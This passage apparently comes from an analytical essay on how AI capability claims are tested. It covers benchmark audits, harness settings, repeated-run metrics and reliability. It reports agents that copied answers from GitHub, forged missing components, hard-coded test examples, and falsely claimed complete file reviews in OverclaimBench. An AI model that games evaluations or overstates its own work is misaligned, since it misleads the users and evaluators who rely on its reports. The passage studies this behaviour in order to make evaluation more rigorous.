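A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, the researchers fit a curve to the model's results at each level, leaving out questions that make a higher demand on any other scale. The model's abilities on the 18 scales form its profile. In a simplified example from their 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues take a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. They predict failure because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability is only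 2.

Profiles can explain scores that otherwise seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, respectively, while hard OlymMATH questions require around 4 and sometimes 5.

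For each model, the researchers trained a separate predictor, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability that the model will succeed. They compared it with a predictor based on word embeddings and with a language model they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

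The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
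| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"New" here means new to the predictor, which had learned from the model's results on other questions. Predictive accuracy fell least with the demand ratings when the questions became less familiar. Their probabilities also stayed fairly accurate, differing from actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But an AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor ranks one pair in four wrongly. It scored lower on models trained to reason at length, with an AUROC of 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in their question set, including a shortage of very hard questions.

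An average success rate doesn't show which tasks the agent will fail, so it gives every task the same chance of success. A developer who predicts a separate rate for each kind of task has more ways to be wrong. Suppose the expense agent's developer claims a success rate of 72.5%, and a tester tries 100 simple reports and 100 complicated ones. The agent files 73 of the simple reports and 72 of the complicated ones correctly, which is 145 out of 200 and matches the claim exactly. If the developer had instead predicted 95% on simple reports and 50% on complicated ones, the predicted average would be the same, but getting only 73 simple reports right instead of 95 would refute the claim.

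This works only if the developer can't change the ratings afterwards. If it could decide after a failure that the report had really been a level 5, the prediction would be as hard to falsify as any vague claim. The developer would have to publish the rubrics, the exact version of the model that applies them and the trained predictor. It would also need to extend the method to agents, because Zhou and colleagues tested language models on text questions, few of which resembled the tasks agents do. The accuracy in the table may not carry over to an agent that spends an hour in an accounting system.

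Researchers can also use demand ratings to check what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as *sensitive* to an ability if its questions had an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale and varied enough in level. They counted it as *specific* if the average demand on every unrelated scale was below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. One test of medical calculation, for instance, was sensitive mainly to how well a model can find details in a long text.

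### Theories of capability and claims about mechanisms

In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that developers rely on a theory of what capability is whenever they report a score, and should state that theory. An average treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which many school tests use, gives more credit for hard questions. Its simplest form is the ability-minus-difficulty formula that the NIST researchers fitted to their 22 language models. Other theories break a task into skills and assume, for example, that a system can answer a question only if it has mastered every skill involved.

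Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same results, from seven small open models on eight tasks with each question worded in several ways, and their conclusions depended on the theory. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but under item response theory its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier. Under one skill-based theory, weak social reasoning explained the models' poor results. Another explained part of those results by a lack of general knowledge, and its estimates of the models' social reasoning were much higher.

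A developer could therefore try several theories and publish the most flattering result. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to record on a card what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they allowed for, and whether other theories lead to the same conclusion. The card would prevent this selection only if evaluators completed its first three parts before the test.

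It is debatable whether a buyer needs a theory. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the view that a test that reliably predicts success is valid for that purpose, even if nobody can say what ability explains the success. Jo and Wilson accept that results in actual use are the final standard, but reply that without a theory people can't tell what a score predicts. For a narrow claim about filing expense reports, the first view seems right, because the buyer can count correct reports. A theory matters more when the developer wants to extend the claim to tasks that nobody has tested.

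In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) goes further and proposes deriving the test from the mechanism the claim implies. The evaluator specifies the capability, identifies the theory behind it, works out what a system would need in order to have it, and checks whether the proposed test would distinguish such a system from an imitation. A benchmark fails this check if a system can pass the benchmark without having the mechanism.

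Kalaitzidis demonstrates the procedure on a 2026 proposal for "autonomous learning", the ability to keep learning from the world without engineers managing the process. A test that counts how many attempts a system needs to master a task would not establish this, since a system could reach the target through its earlier training. Similarly, if a developer claimed that its expense agent "learns your company's rules", an agent that already knew the usual rules would pass an ordinary test. A better test would introduce an unusual rule, have an accountant correct the agent once, and see whether it applied the rule to later reports.

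Unlike most advocates of a method, Kalaitzidis says what would count against it. People should reject the method if standard benchmarks predict the relevant behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as the method's own tests do. This is a real commitment, but a loose one, because it sets no margin and doesn't define "genuinely new". Kalaitzidis supports the method with an audit of one proposal, not an experiment that could have met the condition for rejection. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the method to commercial agents whose inner workings are secret, and a buyer may not care how the agent gets its reports right.

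### Cost and judgement

Salaudeen and colleagues call it intractable to create a tailored evaluation for every claim, and prefer to ask which claims the existing evidence can support. This saves money, but a developer who words a claim after seeing the results can always make it match the evidence. Narrowing a claim after a disappointing result carries the same risk as adding exceptions after a failure. In both cases, the remedy is to test the new claim on new tasks.

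Automation has made some of the work faster. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one of Zhou and colleagues' scales, so rating all 16,108 questions on 18 scales by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. GPT-4o did the rating instead. Training a predictor for one model then took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned alternative. But the developer still has to run its system on thousands of tasks, which costs much more for an agent than for a model that answers questions.

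The objection about judgement is harder to answer. Salaudeen and colleagues rate the evidence for each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and they call these ratings subjective. "Reasonable" means somebody has dealt with the obvious risks, and they offer no final checklist. A developer that writes the claim, chooses the assumptions and rates its own evidence can produce a long validity argument that includes no test the claim could fail. A benchmark score is cruder evidence, but the developer can't change it by arguing.

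Salaudeen and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how much risk is acceptable, bringing in outside auditors and domain experts, and publishing the reasons for the decision. They would require independent replication for claims where an error could do serious harm. These steps involve more people in the judgement, but those people could still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

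Listing a claim's assumptions makes the claim easier to attack. The developer has to defend every assumption, but a critic can pick the weakest, as Freiesleben and Zezulka advise. For example, a developer might claim that an agent files 90% of reports correctly, on the assumption that other companies' reports resemble those in the test. A buyer that doubts this assumption can run the agent on 50 of its own reports instead of repeating the whole evaluation. If the agent files only 35 correctly, the 90% figure doesn't apply to that company.

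## Does a test score show that the agent can do the work?

Most buyers won't test an agent on 50 of their own reports before they pay for it. They will look at a published score and assume that an agent that did well on the test will do well in their office. People who favour benchmark results tend to treat this assumption as a reasonable guess, while people who want evidence fitted to the claim expect the developer to justify it. Recent benchmark audits give buyers good reasons to ask for that justification.

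### How benchmark designers support their scores

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, used a small language model to screen the likely ones, and had 29 experts read those that remained. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence its designers offered.

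Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others would struggle to tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the score reflects the intended ability, but this is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors suggested that their design captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain request into a working database query. Many of the rest used exam questions, mock websites or invented conversations.

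Questions taken from an exam or textbook can make a test easier than the work. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. An expense benchmark that took its receipts from an accounting textbook might have the same weakness.

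The review's figures are approximate. Two reviewers coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another team might have reported somewhat different percentages. The review also includes no papers after 2024, so it misses several of the agent benchmarks that developers now cite. A test may still be good even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of validity.

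### An agent that does nothing

An agent benchmark can go wrong in more ways than a list of questions, because its designer also has to build a working environment and judge an open-ended result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the scoring program records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, with items such as clearing out old data between tasks and checking whether an agent could pass by guessing.

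τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, lacks task validity. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and a good agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. This makes other scores on the test look less impressive. If an agent scores 50% and passes everything that the empty agent passes, it has completed only 12 of the other 62 tasks in every hundred, or 19%.

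Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The researchers report that such flaws can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. In that worst case, an agent whose true score is 20% could appear to score 40%. On WebArena, a test of using websites, errors in checking the agent's answers against the correct ones overstated performance by 5.2%.

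The airline tasks also had faults that made agents look worse than they were. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied records of 13 models' runs and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks, the answer key conflicted with the company policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. On average, the models succeeded five times out of five on 20.8% of all the tasks and on 40.0% of the tasks without errors.

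These averages imply that models succeeded only about 1.6% of the time on the faulty half. Either wrong answer keys or very hard tasks would explain that. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises the average regardless of why agents failed them. They checked each task by hand, so the doubling is credible to the extent that they could tell faulty tasks from hard ones.

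A developer can easily run an agent that does nothing and publish its score, which shows how many tests an agent can pass without doing the work. If the expense agent should leave 30 of 100 test reports unfiled, an agent that never files anything will score 30%.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, is the best-documented case of a score losing its meaning. Its tasks are problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its own fix must then pass a set of automated tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

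Programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that is also correct. They may require a detail that the task description never mentions, or fail because of how a particular computer is set up. OpenAI therefore had engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable measure of the ability to solve real software problems, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

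By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests used a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another, the description covered one problem but the tests covered three.

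The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, so it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because the other 362 tasks weren't audited. The 59.4% can't be extrapolated to them, though, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. Even 16.4% is well above the error rate of 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

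If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect agent could score no more than 83.6%. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the project's later release notes. This is contamination, when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers.

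To look for more signs that models had seen the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 questioned them about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but the test didn't measure how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

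The tests could also be too lenient. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), the SWE-ABS project wrote stricter tests and ran them on the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

### The recommended successor

OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks from the data company Scale AI. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the original advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent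 of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

In October, Dan, Da and colleagues at Scale AI and another AI company, Reflection AI, released a repaired version of the benchmark (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). They reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that automated audits had flagged. If the tests required something the instructions left out, an engineer usually added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or its solution, then had to pass the tests by following the new instructions.

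The audits of the two benchmarks produced very different percentages, partly because they counted different things.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed in depth | Result | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | About 82 faulty | At least 16% |
| OpenAI on SWE-Bench Pro, by AI agents and a researcher | 286 of 731 | 200 broken | 27% |
| OpenAI on SWE-Bench Pro, by engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 broken | 34% |
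| Dan and colleagues on SWE-Bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 480 repaired or removed | 66% |

In 223 of the tasks counted in the last figure, Dan and colleagues changed only the grading files, for example to stop the program from running irrelevant tests. The figure therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks were unfair.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions. One task asked for a list of installed applications, and agents reported "Sample.app" where the test expected "Sample". No system had solved it before the repair. When the new instructions mentioned removing the ".app" ending, all five systems that the researchers compared did so. The score therefore supports the claim that the agent nearly always succeeds when the instructions include everything that matters,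 but many customers don't write instructions that complete.

Dan and colleagues also acknowledge they can't rule out memorisation, because the original fixes were public before developers trained these models. They did stop agents from looking up the fixes during the test. In an earlier round with internet access, one model copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. Without GitHub, it passed only 237 of those tasks. Some agents that couldn't download a component they needed made a fake one. Their fixes passed in their own workspaces but failed when the researchers graded them in a clean copy.

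OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. That should reduce contamination, but it won't necessarily produce clear tasks. *TestJack* (2026) judged 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark to be underspecified, although the benchmark's designers had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them.

### Whether a pass means finished work

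Even a fair test may accept work that a customer would send back. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written PRs for SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written PRs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written PRs that had passed the tests.

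Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. A developer whose agent "passes the tests for 60% of issues" could therefore be wrong to claim that it "resolves 60% of issues". METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually get to revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have overtaken.

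Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read the logs, meaning the full record of an agent's instructions, actions and grading. An agent that works out a fix gets the same score as one that finds the answer in the project's history. On the sound airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar success rates, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to break company policy when customers pressed for an exception.

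Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters because a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, where the shortcut it used may not exist. Suppose the expense agent gets every category right because somebody left the accountant's corrected reports in the test folder. Its score would be useless to a company whose reports nobody has corrected yet. A better-designed test would have left those reports out, but the forged components in SWE-Bench Pro suggest that designers won't anticipate every shortcut.

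The amount of reading is a more serious difficulty. Logs can run to millions of words, so evaluators have other language models read them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues think that spotting one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and recommend comparing a sample of the model's judgements with human ones. People could check all 50 tasks in the airline study, but with thousands of tasks they would have to rely on the sample.

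An agent's account of its work cannot replace the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, a set of file-review jobs given to agents based on 12 models. The jobs included checking a billing service for security faults and a collection of mathematical proofs for errors. The model could take in all the files for a job at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

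In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. It wrote a misleading report in 622 of those runs (80.4%), or 55% of all runs. In 409 it claimed a complete review, and in 213 it didn't mention the unread files. When the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% when it had opened every file.

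Smyth and colleagues warn against generalising these rates to all agent tasks. OverclaimBench has only five scenarios, and its designers made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A language model judged which reports were misleading, although the evidence of what each agent had read came directly from the logs. The study is still a good reason not to use an agent's own report of success as the test of success in a capability claim.

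The examples developers use to tune an agent can also mislead them. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers. In ten of the tasks, the builder started with only a written requirement and two example cases, which it could use to test its work as it went. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six cases that the builder hadn't seen. Of 50 attempts at these tasks, 11 scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples, but those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of those 11 agents had the two examples written directly into its code.

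Part of this drop was built into the study, because the examples covered only a small part of the written requirement and the unseen cases covered more. Another set of tasks, in which the builders had to improve an existing agent, gives a fairer comparison because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The improved agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. This result comes from 25 runs with five models, none of them among the strongest now available.

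*OWE-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in engineering work. In its eight software tasks, scores averaged 20.1 points higher on the cases visible during development than on hidden cases. Still, the attempt with the best visible score did 4.9 points better on the hidden cases than an attempt picked at random. As with ImageNet, a developer could use visible scores to choose between versions, but not as a success rate.

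### Errors that outsiders could find

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that people discovered most of these faults because the scores were specific and the tasks were public. Zhu and colleagues could run an empty agent on τ-bench. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of that whole benchmark and judges 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable.

This is a good argument for specific claims, but it doesn't help a buyer who relied on a score before anyone found the benchmark's faults. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI withdrew its support. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explains part of the delay. Some faults appear only when agents are good enough to find an unexpected solution, or to complete a task that the grader wrongly marks as failed. Others arise after publication, when there are changes to a website or software package that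 a task depends on. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) therefore argues that designers must keep repairing agent benchmarks, as they would any other software. A claim that cites a score should then name the versions of both the benchmark and the agent.

These errors don't reliably cancel out, although defenders can also point out that strict tests lower scores while lenient tests and memorised answers raise them. Suppose that in a benchmark of 100 tasks, ten are impossible and any agent passes another ten. An agent that succeeds on half of the remaining 80 scores 50%, which is accurate. An agent that succeeds on 95% of them scores 86%, and a tester would wrongly reject its developer's claim of at least 90%.

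The developer and the tester can avoid this by checking the tasks and agreeing which ones to drop before the agent attempts any of them.

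## How setup, effort and repeated runs change a claim

Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark tasks and get very different scores. Each has to choose the harness and tools, how long the model may reason, how much a run may cost, and how many attempts count. These choices often change the score by more than the difference between rival products.

### One model, several scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000. With an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the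 adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, so the harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did.

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% and explains in a footnote that OpenAI changed two settings to match real-world use better. The same row gives 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW traces to the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so if Sol had been run with those settings, Astra would probably still have been far ahead, but by less than the row shows.

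Both of Astra's scores are correct. Customers may see something like the higher one if their software preserves the model's reasoning, but may not if the software discards it.

Tools can matter as much as the harness. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on a test of reading specialised charts, and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the image. On a test of working with professional PDFs, it scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them. Readers therefore can't correct for missing tools by adding a standard amount to a score.

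The form of the input matters too. OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark created by Databricks, consists of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the text of the documents and measured 67.1%. Databricks tested Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, on images of the pages and measured 57.9%. An expense agent that its developer tested on typed-out receipts might likewise do worse with photographs.

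Safeguards also affect the score. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. In another of Anthropic's coding tests, the safeguards caused a different model to handle at least one turn in 72% of Fable's runs, although that model handled under 1% of all turns.

More reasoning doesn't always help. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, fails any solution that changes files outside the task. Fable 5.1 did best on it at medium effort, because at higher settings it made more small changes that nobody had requested. Using more tokens can also make the work faster instead of more accurate. On a test of rebuilding programs, a team of five agents used more tokens than a single agent but reached a given score in half the time. A claim that an agent finishes within an hour should therefore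 state how many copies of it were working and how many tokens they used.

### Four coding scores from one week

In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all announced new models, and all four had scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long software tasks. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, lists the scores and warns that they did not come from one controlled experiment. The table compares the developers' own pages, which support this warning: Anthropic's system card, OpenAI's launch page, Meta's product page *Muse Spark 1.3* and the text of Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Google's score comes from Marie because the launch text does not include one.

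| Model | Score | Reasoning effort | Runs per task | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | Maximum | Not on this page | Not on this page |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% | Best result at any level | Not on this page | Not on this page |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% | Not on this page | Not on this page | Not on this page |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% | Maximum | 5 | Not named |

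Google and Meta publish separate pages on their methods, which may give some of the missing details. But a buyer who reads only the announcements can't tell whether the four models had the same tools, time limits or number of attempts.

The top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other, or less than two tasks out of 113. How a developer picks its score could account for a gap that large. OpenAI reports its highest score across effort levels, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose five effort levels had the same true success rate and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points. The best of the five would then be about 2.3 points too high on average.

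Meta's score came from a "max reasoning" configuration that customers couldn't use because Meta was holding it back for safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. Meta compares this score with the 55.0% that the previous version of the model scored at a lower effort level, so a reader can't tell how much of the 20-point gain came from the new version and how much from the extra reasoning.

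Developers can report very different scores for the same model. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reports 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta's page lists 50.3%. Anthropic used a private set of tasks, and Meta's page doesn't specify which tasks it used. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, Anthropic reports 75.4% and Meta 68.3%. Anthropic used a newer release of the tasks with further corrections, and warns against comparing its results with those from earlier releases. Neither company's score can be used to refute the other's unless someone shows that the tests were the same.

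Some of the comparison scores are second-hand. Marie accepts quoting a published score if the source is clear and the test was the same, but objects when a company tunes the setup for its own model and uses older or less carefully tuned results for its rivals. As evidence of copying, Marie reports that OpenAI's table repeats Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 figures exactly, including 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5. However, OpenAI's page lists 44.5% and 52.6% for those models, so OpenAI may have changed the table since.

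Anthropic's account of its Terminal-Bench 4.0 results is a good model for reporting a score. It names the harness (Claude Code in a stripped-down mode), the effort level, the number of runs per task (10 or 15) and the standard error (1.6 to 2 points). It also compares its results with the public leaderboard, where Opus 5 scores 51.8%, half a point below Anthropic's measurement. An outsider could repeat this test and would know how large a difference to expect from chance.

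### What benchmark papers record

Researchers also leave out details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't decide which report to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

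They then scored 12 well-known papers that introduce benchmarks, eight for agents and four for older question-and-answer or coding tests. The scores covered five kinds of information: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Each kind scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if partially disclosed and 1 if disclosed. A perfect average was meant to show that a competent reader could attempt to repeat the run.

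The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models. None identified its test environment by a digest, a code computed from the contents of a software image that lets readers check whether the image has changed. Several gave only a label such as "latest", which the owner can later attach to a different image. Many papers also left out the date of the run, although companies sometimes start serving a new model under an old name.

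These scores are rough. One person did all the scoring and, for two agent papers, used only the abstract and the project's website because a converted copy of the paper wouldn't load. The rules also seem uneven. SWE-bench got half a point for its settings and AgentBench got a full point, although both reported how they generated answers and how many attempts they allowed, and neither named the software that ran the openly available models. The papers don't give a cost, however, and that finding doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

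Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They suggest that the harness automatically write a file of settings at the end of each run, which they estimate takes about 30 lines of code in an existing harness. A developer could attach the same file to a capability claim.

### At least once or every time

The number of attempts affects a score in two opposite ways. Some developers report *pass@k*, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries. Others report *pass^k*, the share on which it succeeds in all *k*. If every try has the same probability of success *p* and the tries are independent, then:

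pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 60% success rate would have a 99.0% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (pass@5) and a 7.8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Both figures are accurate, so its developer could advertise 99.0% while a critic cites 7.8%.

Real results are less extreme because some tasks are easier for an agent than others. If an agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its average, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 60%, and more tries would not change them. With the same average but a mixture of easy, hard and uncertain tasks, pass@5 falls between 60% and 99.0%, and pass^5 between 7.8% and 60%. Runs of the same task can also share a cause of failure, such as a website that is down all afternoon.

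In Anthropic's results on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and business tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of single tries. If every try had independently had that chance of success, the agent would be expected to succeed at least once in three tries on 98.9% of tasks (pass@3) and all three times on 47.1% (pass^3). The actual figures were 81.5% and 73.1%, because the agent succeeded all three times on 79 tasks, failed all three times on 20, and had mixed results on only nine.

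| Model | One try | At least once in three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |

Fable 5.1 comes last on the middle measure and ties for first on the strictest. Opus 4.8 leads on the middle measure, although it is an older model. The top models differ by only a few tasks, and Fable 5.1 ran with safeguards that the others didn't have, so the table is poor evidence about which model is better. But it does show that a developer could choose the measure that suits its model.

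OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can work out how compiled programs function. If every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the agent would have solved 96% within four. Developers can't calculate an agent's success rate over four attempts from its rate on one, so they have to run repeated attempts to support a claim about them.

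A company that can easily recognise a correct result may find pass@k useful. For example, programmers with a good set of tests can generate several fixes and keep one that passes. The company with the expense agent has no such check and files each report only once. It should use the single-try rate to predict its total errors, and repeated runs to learn whether it can predict which reports will go wrong.

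### Reliability beyond the average

Repeated runs measure only part of what engineers mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their comment to NIST for Princeton University describes the 12 measures they used, in four groups. The table adds an invented claim about the expense agent for each group.

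| Dimension | What the researchers measured | A claim that a test could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, steps and costs stay the same across runs | Five runs lead to the same decision on at least 95% of reports |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives rewording, changed data formats and software faults | Rewording the request lowers the success rate by at most 2 points |
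| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | At least 98% of the reports it marks "certain" are correct |
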